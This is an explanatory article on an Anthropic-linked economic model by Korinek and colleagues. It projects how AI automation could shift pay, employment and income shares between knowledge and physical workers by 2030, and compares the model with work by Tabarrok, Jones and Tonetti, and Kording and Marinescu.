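For every 1,000 workers in the model, 624 have knowledge jobs and 376 have other jobs. In the substantial scenario, AI takes over work that occupied 90 of the knowledge workers, and new tasks occupy about 22. AI also helps some of the others work faster, which saves the time of another 6 after allowing for extra sales. Net of the new tasks, about 74 people are no longer needed for their old work.

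Some of those 74 people can stay in knowledge work. In a richer economy, buyers want more of everything that people still do, including the knowledge work that AI hasn't reached. The model spreads the 74 across all the remaining work in proportion to its size, which leaves 594 people in knowledge jobs and 406 in other jobs. Knowledge employment falls by 30 people, or 4.8 percent.

By the same calculation, the extreme scenario frees about 280 of the 1,000 workers. After they spread out, 478 people work in knowledge jobs and 522 in other jobs, so knowledge employment falls by 23 percent and other employment has to grow by 39 percent.

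Korinek and colleagues call these numbers targets. They show where employment would settle if people could change occupations freely and everyone earned the same wage.

The model assumes an elasticity of substitution below one, so knowledge employment falls whatever values a user chooses for the five inputs, unless AI only automates tasks and new tasks replace every one of them. The model can therefore estimate how large the fall would be under given assumptions, but it can't test whether employment would fall at all. Some of the reviewers questioned this and suggested that exposed occupations might grow.

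A less visible assumption favours knowledge workers. Korinek and colleagues apply the same low elasticity, 0.5, to two versions of the same task, such as a contract review by AI and one by a lawyer. Clients in the model switch to the AI review only as fast as the diffusion input allows, even when it is much cheaper. In reality, many clients would probably see the two reviews as close substitutes, and lawyers who still work without AI would have to compete with its price.

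### Layoffs and job searches month by month

Few people can move freely between occupations, so the model follows workers one month at a time.

1. *The target falls.* As AI spreads, the number of knowledge workers employers would want at the common wage goes down each month.
2. *Pay adjusts slowly.* Employers could keep everyone if knowledge pay fell far enough. In the main scenarios, pay closes only half of the gap to that lower level in a year, or about 6 percent of the gap in a month.
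3. *Employers cut jobs.* At the pay they are actually offering, they want fewer people than they have. They first leave vacancies unfilled when people quit, and then lay off the rest. Suppose a bank with 1,000 analysts wants to lose 15 in a month. In normal times about 6 would quit, so the bank lays off 9. When jobs become hard to find, fewer people quit and the bank has to lay off more.
4. *Displaced workers search.* They look for jobs in both groups, but employers in the other occupations are much less likely to hire them than someone with experience there. In normal times, going by past job switching, a knowledge worker's search in the other occupations counts for 17 percent of a local worker's search. Korinek and colleagues lower this to 8 percent in the substantial scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme case, 100 laid-off programmers looking for construction, transport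 or care work have the same effect on hiring as 4 experienced workers.
5. *The other occupations hire.* They don't advertise all the jobs they need to fill at once. They advertise 10 percent of the shortfall a month in the modest scenario, 25 percent in the substantial one and 50 percent in the extreme one.

The last two assumptions have opposite effects. In the extreme scenario, displaced workers have the lowest chance of switching occupations, but employers in the other occupations also recruit fastest. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can estimate either number precisely, because AI has not yet displaced many workers.

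In the extreme scenario, the paper's figures imply that jobs outside knowledge work grow by about 13 percent by 2030, a third of the 39 percent needed to meet the target. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) reports that nearly 14 percent of all workers lose their jobs to AI in this scenario, and fewer than half of them find new ones.

### Results for 2030

The table gives the main results for the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues report pay as a difference from the no-AI path. The row for the change since mid-2026 adds back the 1.67 percent annual pay growth they assume would have happened without AI.

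| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average pay, against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Knowledge pay, against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Knowledge pay, change since mid-2026 | +6.0% | +6.4% | +5.7% | −6.2% |
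| Other pay, against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Knowledge employment, change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, an office manager earning $60,000 in mid-2026 would earn about $56,300 in 2030, after inflation. That is 11.5 percent less than the $63,600 they would earn without AI, but about 6 percent less than their 2026 pay.

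Anthropic's companion page says that knowledge workers' wages "don't rise" in the substantial scenario. In the paper, their pay ends 0.3 percent below a no-AI path that rises by 6 percent, so it grows by nearly 6 percent, and AI's contribution to their pay is roughly zero. The page also says that knowledge pay falls by more than 10 percent in the extreme scenario. That figure is also relative to the no-AI path, and the fall from today's pay is about half as large.

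Other workers do much better. In the extreme scenario, their pay ends about 42 percent above its mid-2026 level, partly because displaced knowledge workers move into their occupations slowly.

The modest scenario is close to the estimates of economists who expect little from AI, such as Acemoglu. The substantial scenario resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies published in 2023, and answers from a survey of US adults imply similar results. The extreme scenario resembles accounts of artificial general intelligence more than ordinary economic forecasts. Its unemployment rate of 11.9 percent is higher than the annual peak after the 2008 financial crisis, which was just under 10 percent.

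According to Korinek and colleagues, almost all of the divergence between the three scenarios comes after 2027, and current data can't rule out any of them. In an interview with Brown, Korinek said the next year or two would show how fast AI's capabilities, adoption and productivity gains were rising. Brown adds that unrelated economic shocks could hide the early signs.

Other economists most doubt the result of 15 percent annual growth. US growth reached only 4.7 percent in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. In *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, Nolan (2026) reports the objections of the economist Ben Moll, one of the 18 reviewers. Moll argues that an explosion in growth would need several things to go right at once. Automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has. People would have to keep spending on the things AI makes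 cheap, and there would have to be enough demand for all the new output. AI would have to start improving itself, and there could be no major AI-related cyber incident that damaged trust and investment.

The elasticity of 0.5 already allows for the concern that people spend a smaller share of their money on things as they get cheaper. Korinek and colleagues assume the pace at which AI improves and is adopted, and they leave out the possibility of too little total demand.

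### Lower pay or fewer jobs

The split between lost pay and lost jobs depends on wage rigidity. Korinek and colleagues say economists have not agreed on a value for it. People who stay in their jobs rarely take pay cuts, which would suggest that a gap in pay takes about seven years to halve. But new hires' pay moves almost one for one with productivity. For the main scenarios, the researchers assume that the gap halves in one year, arguing that pay adjusts more easily after a large, visible and permanent shock. Pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020, for example.

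They then reran the extreme scenario with other values and the same technology:

| Extreme scenario in 2030 | Pay adjusts at once | Gap halves in 1 year (main case) | Gap halves in about 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge pay, against the no-AI path | −42.2% | −11.5% | +2.8% |
| Other pay, against the no-AI path | +70.1% | +33.6% | +21.1% |
| Knowledge employment since mid-2026 | −1.3% | −21.5% | −28.5% |
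| Unemployment among knowledge workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| GDP, against the no-AI path | +36.6% | +32.4% | +29.2% |

A 10 percent pay cut leads employers to use only about 5 percent more knowledge labour, so pay has to fall very far to keep nearly everyone in a job, including people whose old tasks have gone.

Knowledge workers as a group lose less income when pay adjusts slowly. Their combined pay ends about 43 percent below its no-AI path if pay adjusts at once, 31 percent below in the main case and about 27 percent below if pay is very rigid. But slower adjustment also makes the economy smaller and increases the losses of people who become unemployed.

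The 42 percent fall is probably too large. With fully flexible pay, workers in other occupations end up earning almost three times as much as knowledge workers, although the two groups earned the same before AI. That gap would presumably lead many knowledge workers to retrain or take a job elsewhere. But in the model, how often people quit depends on how easy it is to find a job, not on the pay gap.

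The tests also weaken the claim that pay for knowledge work will fall below the no-AI path. In the substantial scenario, this pay ends 0.3 percent below the no-AI path in the main case but 1.4 percent above it when pay is very rigid, while unemployment among knowledge workers rises from 4.5 to 5.4 percent.

### The cost of compensating knowledge workers

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Their share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but the economy is about a third larger than it would have been, and 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60. The table shows how the economy's income in 2030 is divided between three groups, for every $100 that the country would have produced without AI.

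| Income in 2030 | No AI | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge workers | $37.40 | $25.80 |
| Other workers | $22.60 | $34.00 |
| Owners of capital | $40.00 | $72.60 |
| Total | $100.00 | $132.40 |

Knowledge workers lose $11.60 and other workers gain $11.40, so the two nearly cancel. The owners of capital receive almost all of the increase in output, although they have to spend part of it replacing worn-out equipment.

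Replacing the $11.60 would take about 9 percent of the larger GDP, or about $4 trillion a year on the $44.4 trillion that Korinek and colleagues project. They compare this to the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined. After this transfer, everyone else would still have far more income than without AI. But they note that no government has ever made transfers on this scale in response to new technology. When workers were displaced in the past, such as by growing imports from China, most of the losses were never compensated.

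Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told NPR that growth this fast would give governments options that are "unimaginable today". Whether they get those options depends on what they tax. Since total pay is the same as without AI, taxes on wages would raise almost nothing extra. Governments would need to tax profits, wealth or consumption. The model also allows for some of the new capital to be foreign-owned, which might make it harder to tax.

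The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) that growth makes it easier than it looks to compensate workers for losses from AI. If AI raises growth from 2 to 5 percent a year for ten years, the labour share can fall from 60 to about 45 percent before workers as a whole are worse off than they would have been without the change. At 10 percent growth, it can fall to 28 percent.

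Compensating workers is harder if growth is slow. In Tabarrok's pessimistic example, AI raises growth only to 2.1 percent and the labour share falls to 56.6 percent. Workers would then need a transfer of 2.7 percent of GDP, which is more than AI would have added, since the economy would be only about 1 percent larger than without it.

The model produces a similar case if AI spreads as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as completely as in the extreme one, and capital expands slowly. GDP in 2030 is then 7.2 percent above the no-AI path. Holding knowledge workers' income at its no-AI level would use up 84 percent of that gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such AI a "so-so" technology, one good enough to replace workers but not much cheaper than they were.

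Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, responds directly to the estimate of 9 percent, and thinks it makes the adjustment look too pessimistic. He gives three reasons:

- *People retire and enter the workforce.* A retiring accountant doesn't have to retrain as a nurse if a young person chooses nursing over accounting. Neither of them becomes unemployed. In the model, new workers join the two groups in proportion to their current size, so this kind of adjustment hardly happens.
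- *Governments can shift taxes from labour to consumption.* With a labour share of 45 percent, workers would bear about 45 cents of each dollar of new consumption tax and save a full dollar of labour tax. A shift worth 5 percent of GDP would leave them better off by 2.75 percent of GDP.
- *Governments have paid large sums before.* US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020. Britain's payments to slaveowners after abolition came to about 5 percent.

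The first point matters over ten years, as Tabarrok says, but has little effect by 2030. The tax shift helps workers as a whole, but the 9 percent loss falls on one group of them. In the extreme scenario, knowledge workers would earn about 43 percent of all pay, so if the relief were proportional to pay, they would get around 1.2 of the 2.75 percent of GDP. Other workers, whose pay has already risen by a third, would get the rest. People without jobs would get no relief from lower taxes on wages, and Tabarrok agrees that they would still need payments. Both of his precedents are smaller than 9 percent, and governments paid them only briefly or once, whereas knowledge workers would need the transfer every year while their income stayed down.

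Tabarrok also reran the scenarios over ten years, using the code behind Anthropic's online tool. In the modest scenario, workers as a whole needed a transfer to be as well off as without AI. In the other two, growth had more than made up for their smaller share.

### Limits that affect the results

The model has one wage for each group, so it can't project pay for a particular occupation. Accountants, for example, are in a group that makes up 62 percent of the workforce, and the wage the model projects is the average for that whole group.

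Having one wage per group also hides some of the losses. In the model, a programmer who moves into roofing immediately earns as much as an experienced roofer. Korinek and colleagues cite evidence that displaced workers who find new jobs typically take pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent, with the largest losses among those who change occupation. The model also assumes equal pay before AI, but knowledge jobs pay more on average, so knowledge workers receive more than 62 percent of all wages. Compensating them for the same percentage loss would therefore cost more than the 9 percent estimate suggests.

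A second gap is that layoffs can't cause a recession in the model. GDP depends on what the economy can produce, and Korinek and colleagues assume that all of it is bought. Nolan points out that large job losses would normally reduce consumer spending and damage the economy further. In the extreme scenario, knowledge workers' combined pay falls by 31 percent, and the owners of capital, who gain the most, probably spend less of each extra dollar than workers do.

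The economist Luca Fornaro, who has studied this feedback, finds that advances in AI can weaken total spending and cause a slump because workers spend a large part of their income. A central bank can turn the slump into a boom by cutting interest rates, but AI makes it harder to keep both inflation and unemployment low, and rates may reach zero before they have fallen far enough. Fornaro suggests also using employment subsidies and labour tax cuts, which lower firms' costs and support workers' incomes. If the feedback is strong, the model's unemployment figures are too low and its GDP figures too high, especially in the extreme scenario.

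Other omissions would push the results the opposite way. Several reviewers noted that the model excludes the extra demand from building data centres, which raises employment while construction lasts. More than one thought it might underestimate how much AI speeds up research. In the model, research gets a share of GDP that doesn't depend on AI, so research spending grows with the economy, but useful ideas take years to accumulate. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. New ideas also don't improve AI in the model, and Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of AI's effect on research is probably a lower bound. Faster research would raise output, but if it also improved AI, AI could displace knowledge workers sooner.

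## Why pay for physical work can rise when knowledge work is automated

In the model by Korinek and colleagues, pay for roofers, drivers and care workers rises above the no-AI path in all three scenarios, and by a third in the extreme one, even though AI doesn't make these workers more productive. Their pay rises because people in a richer economy want more roofs repaired, for example, and few of those who lose office jobs can do that work.

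### From more output to higher pay

Suppose a town has 100 roofers, and AI makes the town 10 percent richer, mainly by cutting the cost of legal, accounting and design work. If people spend their extra income in the same proportions as before, they will want 10 percent more roofing at the old price. Roofers still work at the same speed, so the town needs 110 of them. Learning the trade takes time, and only four people have joined it so far.

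The 104 roofers cannot do the work of 110, so they raise their prices until enough customers put off their repairs. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, a 10 percent price increase cuts the amount of roofing customers buy by about 5 percent. The price therefore has to rise about 12 percent to reduce demand from 110 roofers to 104, and roofers' pay rises with it.

Korinek and colleagues use the same reasoning for all the other occupations together:

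employment = output × pay^(−σ)

Each quantity is a ratio to its level without AI, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution across tasks. Rearranged to give pay, the equation becomes:

pay = (output / employment)^(1/σ)

If output grows 10 percent and the number of roofers grows 4 percent, output rises about 6 percent relative to the number of roofers. With σ at 0.5, the exponent is 2, so roofers' pay rises by roughly 12 percent ((1.10 / 1.04)² ≈ 1.12).

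The equation assumes that demand for physical work grows in step with output and that the price of that work moves in step with pay. Pay would rise less, or not at all, if robots could do the repairs or if the new wealth went to people who wanted little physical work done.

### The extreme scenario

In the extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 1.324 times its no-AI level, and pay in the other occupations is 1.336 times its no-AI level. The number of workers must then be:

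1.324 × 1.336^(−0.5) = 1.145

The other occupations therefore have between 14 and 15 percent more workers than they would have had without AI. This is slightly more than their growth of about 13 percent since mid-2026, because in the model AI had already moved a few workers by then. In the larger economy, people would buy 32 percent more physical work at the old price, but there are only about 14.5 percent more workers to do it. The economy's output per physical worker is 1.156 times its no-AI level, and squaring that ratio gives the 34 percent rise in pay.

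If nobody had moved, pay would have been 75 percent above its no-AI level (1.324² = 1.75). This estimate is slightly too high, because output would have been lower if the people who moved had stayed unemployed.

The test in which knowledge workers' pay adjusts at once comes close to this situation. Employers keep nearly all their office staff, so few office workers compete with electricians. Output is 1.366 times its no-AI level, and pay in the other occupations is 1.70 times its no-AI level. Under the equation, both figures together imply only about 5 percent more workers in those occupations than without AI.

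### How much depends on the elasticity

The table repeats the calculation with other elasticities, keeping output at 1.324 and the movement of workers the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in other workers' pay, with 14.5% more workers | Rise if nobody had moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 155% |
| 0.5 (the model's value) | 34% | 75% |
| 1 | 16% | 32% |
| 1.34 | 11% | 23% |
| 2 | 8% | 15% |

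As the elasticity increases from 0.5 to 2, the pay gain shrinks by more than three-quarters. When roof repairs become more expensive, customers with an elasticity of 2 shift their spending to other things, perhaps to the legal and design services that AI has made cheap.

The top row is the least realistic, because output would not grow as much if the elasticity were that low. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) describes tasks with an elasticity below one as weak links, because the scarcest task limits total output however much the economy produces of everything else. In the Anthropic model, suppose the number and productivity of workers in the other occupations stayed the same while all remaining tasks became free. Output could then grow to at most 4.4 times its starting level with an elasticity of 0.5, and could not double with an elasticity of 0.3.

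Published estimates support several rows of the table. Korinek and colleagues took the value of 0.5 from a study by Acemoglu and Restrepo, and trace it to an estimate in Humlum's *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (2019). Humlum used Danish records that link workers, firms and industrial robots, and found that firms adopting robots expanded, laid off production workers and hired technical staff. His estimate covers three broad groups of occupations. The evidence for 0.5 therefore comes from factories that bought robots, and it may not be a good guide to how households and firms choose between AI-written contracts and plumbing.

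Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity across tasks. (Jones also worked on the Anthropic model.) They start from estimates of how easily firms replace workers with machines in general. One review puts the average at 0.3, and two recent studies find 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity across tasks must be lower than these figures. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them for tasks that machines already do, and also give them some tasks that people used to do. The estimates include both responses, but the elasticity across tasks covers only the first.

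They also point to computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s, and computing has become far cheaper. If buyers could easily replace other things with computing, computers would earn a growing share of income. Their share of business income rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This is good evidence that computing and the rest of production are complements. It is weaker evidence about AI, which can do whole tasks that earlier computers could only help with.

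Other studies give values above one. Korinek and colleagues cite *Changes in Between-Group Inequality* (Burstein, Morales and Vogel, 2019), a study of computers and American wages between 1984 and 2003, as an example of estimates based on occupations. *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) uses an elasticity of 1.34, taken from earlier research, between the output of nine occupational groups.

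*AI and jobs*, a 2025 review of the research, finds that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour also fall on both sides of one, largely because researchers use different methods and assumptions. According to the review, a figure for the whole economy may be a poor guide to how easily AI replaces workers in a particular firm or industry.

The estimates probably disagree partly because the studies differ in how broadly they group occupations. A client can often replace a lawyer with a paralegal, or a draughtsman with an engineer, so the elasticity between neighbouring occupations should be high. It is much harder to replace a repaired roof with legal advice, which favours an elasticity below one between groups as different as knowledge work and physical work. But none of these studies directly measured substitution between those two groups, and the true figure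 could be well above 0.5 without contradicting any of them.

### The same equation for knowledge workers

Knowledge workers lose pay for related reasons. In the extreme scenario, by 2030 AI is involved in 48 of every 100 hours of the knowledge work that people did before AI. It fully takes over 43 of those 48 hours, and workers lose the pay for them.

In the other 5 hours, people work with AI and produce 2.23 times as much per hour. The price falls to match, and clients buy about 1.5 times as much. That larger amount takes about two-thirds of the original time, which frees between one and two more hours and leaves about 55 of the 100 hours.

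Because the economy is larger, employers also need more of the work that remains. If pay stayed on its no-AI path, they would need 32 percent more, or 73 of the original 100 hours. The people who did the other 27 hours have to move to other occupations, become unemployed, or accept pay low enough for employers to keep them.

The pay equation for knowledge workers therefore has one extra term, the share of the work that survives:

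pay = (surviving share × output / employment)^(1/σ)

In the extreme scenario, employers have about 22 percent fewer knowledge workers than before AI, so their pay is (0.55 × 1.324 / 0.78)², or 0.87 of its no-AI level. This is a fall of about 13 percent. The fall in the paper is 11.5 percent, and rounding explains most of the difference. If every knowledge worker had kept a job, their pay would have been about 0.53 of its no-AI level.

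If the price elasticity of demand is one, clients buy twice as many contract reviews when the price halves, so lawyers who use AI stay just as busy. If the elasticity is higher, law firms need more lawyers. But whatever the elasticity, workers lose the hours that AI takes over completely, unless new tasks replace them.

For this reason, a higher elasticity changes the modest scenario proportionally more than the extreme one. With free movement and an elasticity of 0.5, the other occupations would eventually need 1.3 percent more workers in the modest scenario and 39 percent more in the extreme one. Raising the elasticity to 2 cuts these figures to 0.3 percent and 30 percent. In the extreme scenario, a high elasticity would do little to reduce the number of people who have to change occupation, but it would reduce the rise in pay in the occupations they move to.

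### Why the gap closes as people move

In the extreme scenario, workers in the other occupations earn about 50 percent more than knowledge workers by 2030. The gap lasts only while people have trouble changing occupation. Korinek and colleagues expect a single wage once everyone has adjusted, but their projections stop in 2030, long before that happens.

The paper's equations for an economy where workers move freely between occupations give an idea of where pay would settle. With the extreme scenario's inputs for 2030, the common wage is about 7 percent above the no-AI path. An electrician whose pay was 34 percent above the path during the transition would lose most of that gain, while an office worker whose pay was 11.5 percent below the path would end up above it. If businesses could add as much capital as they wanted at today's rate of return, the common wage would be about 30 percent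 above the path.

Most of the electrician's pay gain in 2030 comes from laid-off office workers being unable to do electrical work. If 25 percent more people worked in the other occupations, rather than 14.5 percent more, and output stayed the same, pay there would be 12 percent above the no-AI path instead of 34 percent. Retraining programmes and easier licensing would help displaced workers but reduce the pay of people already in those trades.

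Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, model an economy without this barrier. They also divide the economy into a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector whose work people can do remotely, and each sector needs the other. They take the elasticity of substitution between the two from research on machines and workers in manufacturing, which estimates it at below one. But workers in their model move freely between sectors, so everyone earns the same wage. In their main simulation, that wage first rises as AI makes the economy more productive, then falls as people crowd into physical work.

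The evidence suggests that real workers fall between these two models. In the data behind the Anthropic model, unemployed sales and office workers take a job outside knowledge work 28 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for managers and professionals. An insurance clerk may find work as a delivery driver more easily than an actuary would, or may be more willing to take it.

Age also appears to affect how readily workers switch occupations. Carpena and Galle estimated how strongly American workers responded to differences in pay between routine and non-routine occupations from 2000 to 2007. When pay in one group rose by 1 percent relative to the other, the ratio of workers in the two groups shifted toward it by about 5.4 percent among people under 33 and 1.4 percent among those over 46. The estimate for the young is imprecise, and the division between routine and non-routine work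 differs from the one between desk and physical work. Still, the results suggest that a pay gap between desk and physical work would close mainly through young people choosing trades, with older office workers slower to switch.

*The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) gives another reason to expect slow adjustment. Workers move most easily between jobs that need similar skills, and Fan's map of 306 occupations shows that AI tends to affect clusters of such jobs. A bookkeeper who loses a job might normally apply for payroll or billing work, but AI is likely to have reduced demand there too. Fan concludes that this clustering limits how many people change jobs and makes the effects on pay larger.

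Pay may not keep growing after the gap has closed. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which data keep making machines more productive. If tasks are complements, automation keeps spreading. Higher productivity pushes wages up, but workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, which pushes wages down. In the long run the two effects cancel exactly, and wages stop growing. If tasks are close enough substitutes, automation can stop before it reaches every task, and wages keep rising with productivity. A low elasticity of substitution between tasks may therefore help physical workers during the transition but hold back everyone's pay much later.

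### Baumol's cost argument

In the 1960s, the American economist William Baumol described how pay can rise in work that barely becomes more productive, an effect economists now call Baumol's cost disease. His best-known example was live music, since a string quartet needs as many players and as much time today as it did in Beethoven's day.

Suppose a furniture worker and a barber both earn $20 an hour. A chair takes an hour to make, and a haircut takes half an hour. Better machines then double the number of chairs a worker can make in an hour, and the factory's pay rises to $40. Barbers would leave for the factory unless they earned $40 too, so the price of a haircut rises from $10 to $20. The labour in a chair still costs $20. Barbers' pay has doubled even though they work no faster, and haircuts have become more expensive relative to chairs.

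The same price effect occurs in the AI scenarios. Repairs and care become expensive compared with the services that AI provides, and they take a larger share of spending because buyers cannot easily do without them. In the extreme scenario, the share of national income going to workers in the other occupations rises from about 23 to 26 percent.

In Baumol's argument, barbers earn more because they could take a factory job, and this freedom to move keeps pay equal in the two occupations. Roofers in the extreme scenario earn more because office workers cannot easily become roofers. Knowledge workers' pay is falling, so roofers cannot use a better offer from an office to bargain for a raise. Baumol's argument better fits the economy after the transition, when people have moved and everyone earns the same wage again.

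Jones and Tonetti examine what Baumol's argument implies for growth. They estimate that, on individual tasks, machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Output still grows slowly because the tasks that people do hold it back. In their simulation that treats AI as a continuation of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, compared with 15 percent by 2030 in the extreme scenario. Physical workers' pay rises in the Anthropic model because output grows faster than the number of people who can do physical work. If scarce physical labour also slows the growth of output, as Jones and Tonetti expect, the gain in pay will be smaller and come much later.

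## When pay for physical work would not rise

In the pay equation that Korinek and colleagues use, pay in the other occupations stays on its no-AI path if the number of people doing that work grows as fast as output. In their extreme scenario, output in 2030 is 32 percent above the no-AI path, so cancelling the whole pay gain would take 32 percent more electricians, drivers and care workers. The scenario has only 14.5 percent more. The gain would also shrink or disappear if output grew less, if robots did part of the work, or if people who lost their incomes stopped paying for these workers' services.

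### When displaced workers crowd in

Kording and Marinescu's model has two sectors, and workers can change occupation freely. The physical sector combines workers with physical capital, such as trucks, kitchens and tools. The intelligence sector, which covers remote work, combines workers with AI capital, meaning computing power and the software that runs on it.

This split differs from the one between knowledge and other occupations. Surgery, classroom teaching and arguing a case in court count as physical, because someone has to be there. Kording and Marinescu put the physical share of the American workforce at about 30 percent, based on a 2023 government survey of how many workers have to use their feet or legs on the job.

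They then raise the share of intelligence tasks that AI performs from zero to 100 percent, keeping the stocks of AI capital and physical capital fixed, and calculate where people work and what they earn. Two effects compete:

- *The scale effect.* AI makes intelligence output plentiful, and because the two sectors are complements, an hour of physical work becomes more valuable. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* gives the example of restaurants, where AI could plan the marketing and food purchases so that the staff are as productive as possible.
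- *The reallocation effect.* People who leave desk work crowd into physical work. They share the same kitchens and trucks, so each extra worker adds less.

With the baseline inputs, the wage rises whenever output grows by a larger percentage than the number of physical workers. This is the same rule as in the Anthropic model, with an elasticity of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Solving the published equations gives these results, where 100 is the level before automation:

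| Share of intelligence tasks done by AI | 0% | 30% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 394 | 578 |
| Share of workers in the physical sector | 18% | 60% | 100% |
| Output per physical worker | 100 | 119 | 104 |
| Wage (the same for everyone) | 100 | 133 | 107 |

Up to about 30 percent automation, output grows faster than the physical workforce, and the wage for physical work rises by a third. After that, output grows by another 47 percent while the physical workforce grows by 67 percent, and the wage loses most of its gain.

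These levels are not a forecast. Output jumps so early because Kording and Marinescu put a large stock of AI capital in place before automation starts. They also chose the weight of the physical sector in the economy and the weight of machines within that sector to illustrate a wage that rises and then falls. In *Intelligence saturation*, a blog post about the model, Kording says of this rise and fall, "This isn't a prediction". The baseline therefore shows that the pattern is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. Raising the weight of the physical sector from 0.20 to 0.35 makes the wage rise all the way to full automation.

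The change in pay for physical work depends heavily on whether customers can replace physical things with virtual ones. Someone with a sore knee can visit a physiotherapist or follow an exercise programme that an AI designs and corrects by video. If most patients are happy to switch, physiotherapists can't charge more as the economy gets richer, but former office workers still move into their profession. In the model, with an elasticity of 0.5 between the sectors, the wage at full automation is about 27 percent above its starting level. With 0.6 it is 7 percent above, and with 0.9 it is about 37 percent below. Published estimates of similar elasticities cover a wider range than this, so the model can't show whether wages would end up higher or lower.

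Output moves in the opposite direction from wages and is highest when virtual products easily replace physical ones. Kording and Marinescu therefore see a possible conflict between people who live on wages and people who gain from higher output. One policy they discuss is a tax on virtual substitutes for in-person services during automation.

The fall in wages also depends on the stock of AI capital staying fixed. In the baseline, the same computing power is spread over more and more tasks, so the scale effect runs out while workers keep moving into physical work. Kording and Marinescu also simulate an economy in which AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years and AI capital doubles every six months, growing about a thousandfold. Adding AI to tasks it already performs displaces nobody, but it makes intelligence output cheaper and physical work more valuable. In this simulation,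 wages rise throughout the five years.

Doubling every 24 months also prevents a fall in the wage, as long as the sectors are complements. The wage falls before full automation only when Kording and Marinescu combine this slower growth with an elasticity of 1.33. It then recovers and can keep growing without limit, because virtual output can substitute for the physical output that would otherwise hold the economy back.

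When the sectors are complements, the wage eventually levels off, because a fixed number of workers and machines can't produce unlimited output, even with unlimited intelligence. Marinescu told Penn Today that wages and output growth "just flatten out". But with the baseline inputs, the ceiling is about seven times the starting wage.

In the Anthropic model, few office workers manage to enter the trades before 2030, so crowding is mainly a risk after that. Kording and Marinescu also offer a test that statisticians could run as automation spreads. In their model, automation can lower wages only if the share of people in physical work rises. A stable or falling share would mean that crowding was not yet lowering wages. A rising share would be a warning but not proof, since wages also rise during the first part of the shift into physical work.

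### When machines and data centres are scarce

When more workers move into physical jobs and share the same equipment, each adds less output. In Kording and Marinescu's model, if the economy had twice as much physical capital from the start, the wage at full automation would be about 32 percent above its starting level instead of 7 percent. They therefore suggest subsidising investment in areas such as construction and hospitality.

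AI also needs chips, buildings and electricity for every task it takes over. If the economy can't add this capital quickly, the owners of existing capital can charge more for it, and workers get less of the gain from AI. In Korinek and colleagues' model, each 1 percent rise in the rent on capital lowers average pay by roughly two-thirds of a percent. As a result, average pay in the substantial scenario ends only 1.9 percent above the no-AI path, compared with about 5.5 percent if rents stayed the same.

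How far rents rise depends on the *elasticity of capital supply*, the percentage by which the capital stock grows for each 1 percent rise in rent. Korinek and colleagues use 3. This is half of a published long-run estimate, but higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They justify it by pointing out that AI firms raise money for computing equipment worldwide and can build it in a year or two. They then reran the scenarios with other values:

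| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 (main case) | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme scenario: GDP, against the no-AI path | +21.3% | +32.4% | +37.2% | +43.3% |
| Extreme scenario: average pay | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Extreme scenario: other workers' pay (estimate) | +12% | +34% | +44% | +57% |
| Substantial scenario: average pay | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |

The average covers both groups of workers, and Korinek and colleagues do not report the groups separately in these reruns. The estimates for other workers come from the pay equation and assume that as many people change group as in the main case. With an elasticity of 1, the average worker earns less than in mid-2026, and knowledge workers' pay is more than a quarter below the no-AI path. Electricians and drivers still gain, but only about a third as much as in the main case.

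Even in the extreme scenario, scarce capital alone would therefore not cancel the gain for physical workers, but it could when combined with crowding. If output were 21 percent above the no-AI path and 25 percent more people worked in the other occupations, pay in those occupations would be about 6 percent below the no-AI path.

In the long run, investors keep building machines until the return on them falls back to normal, and workers then receive the productivity gains. Someone who is 55 when the change begins may retire before that happens.

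### When AI replaces workers but saves little

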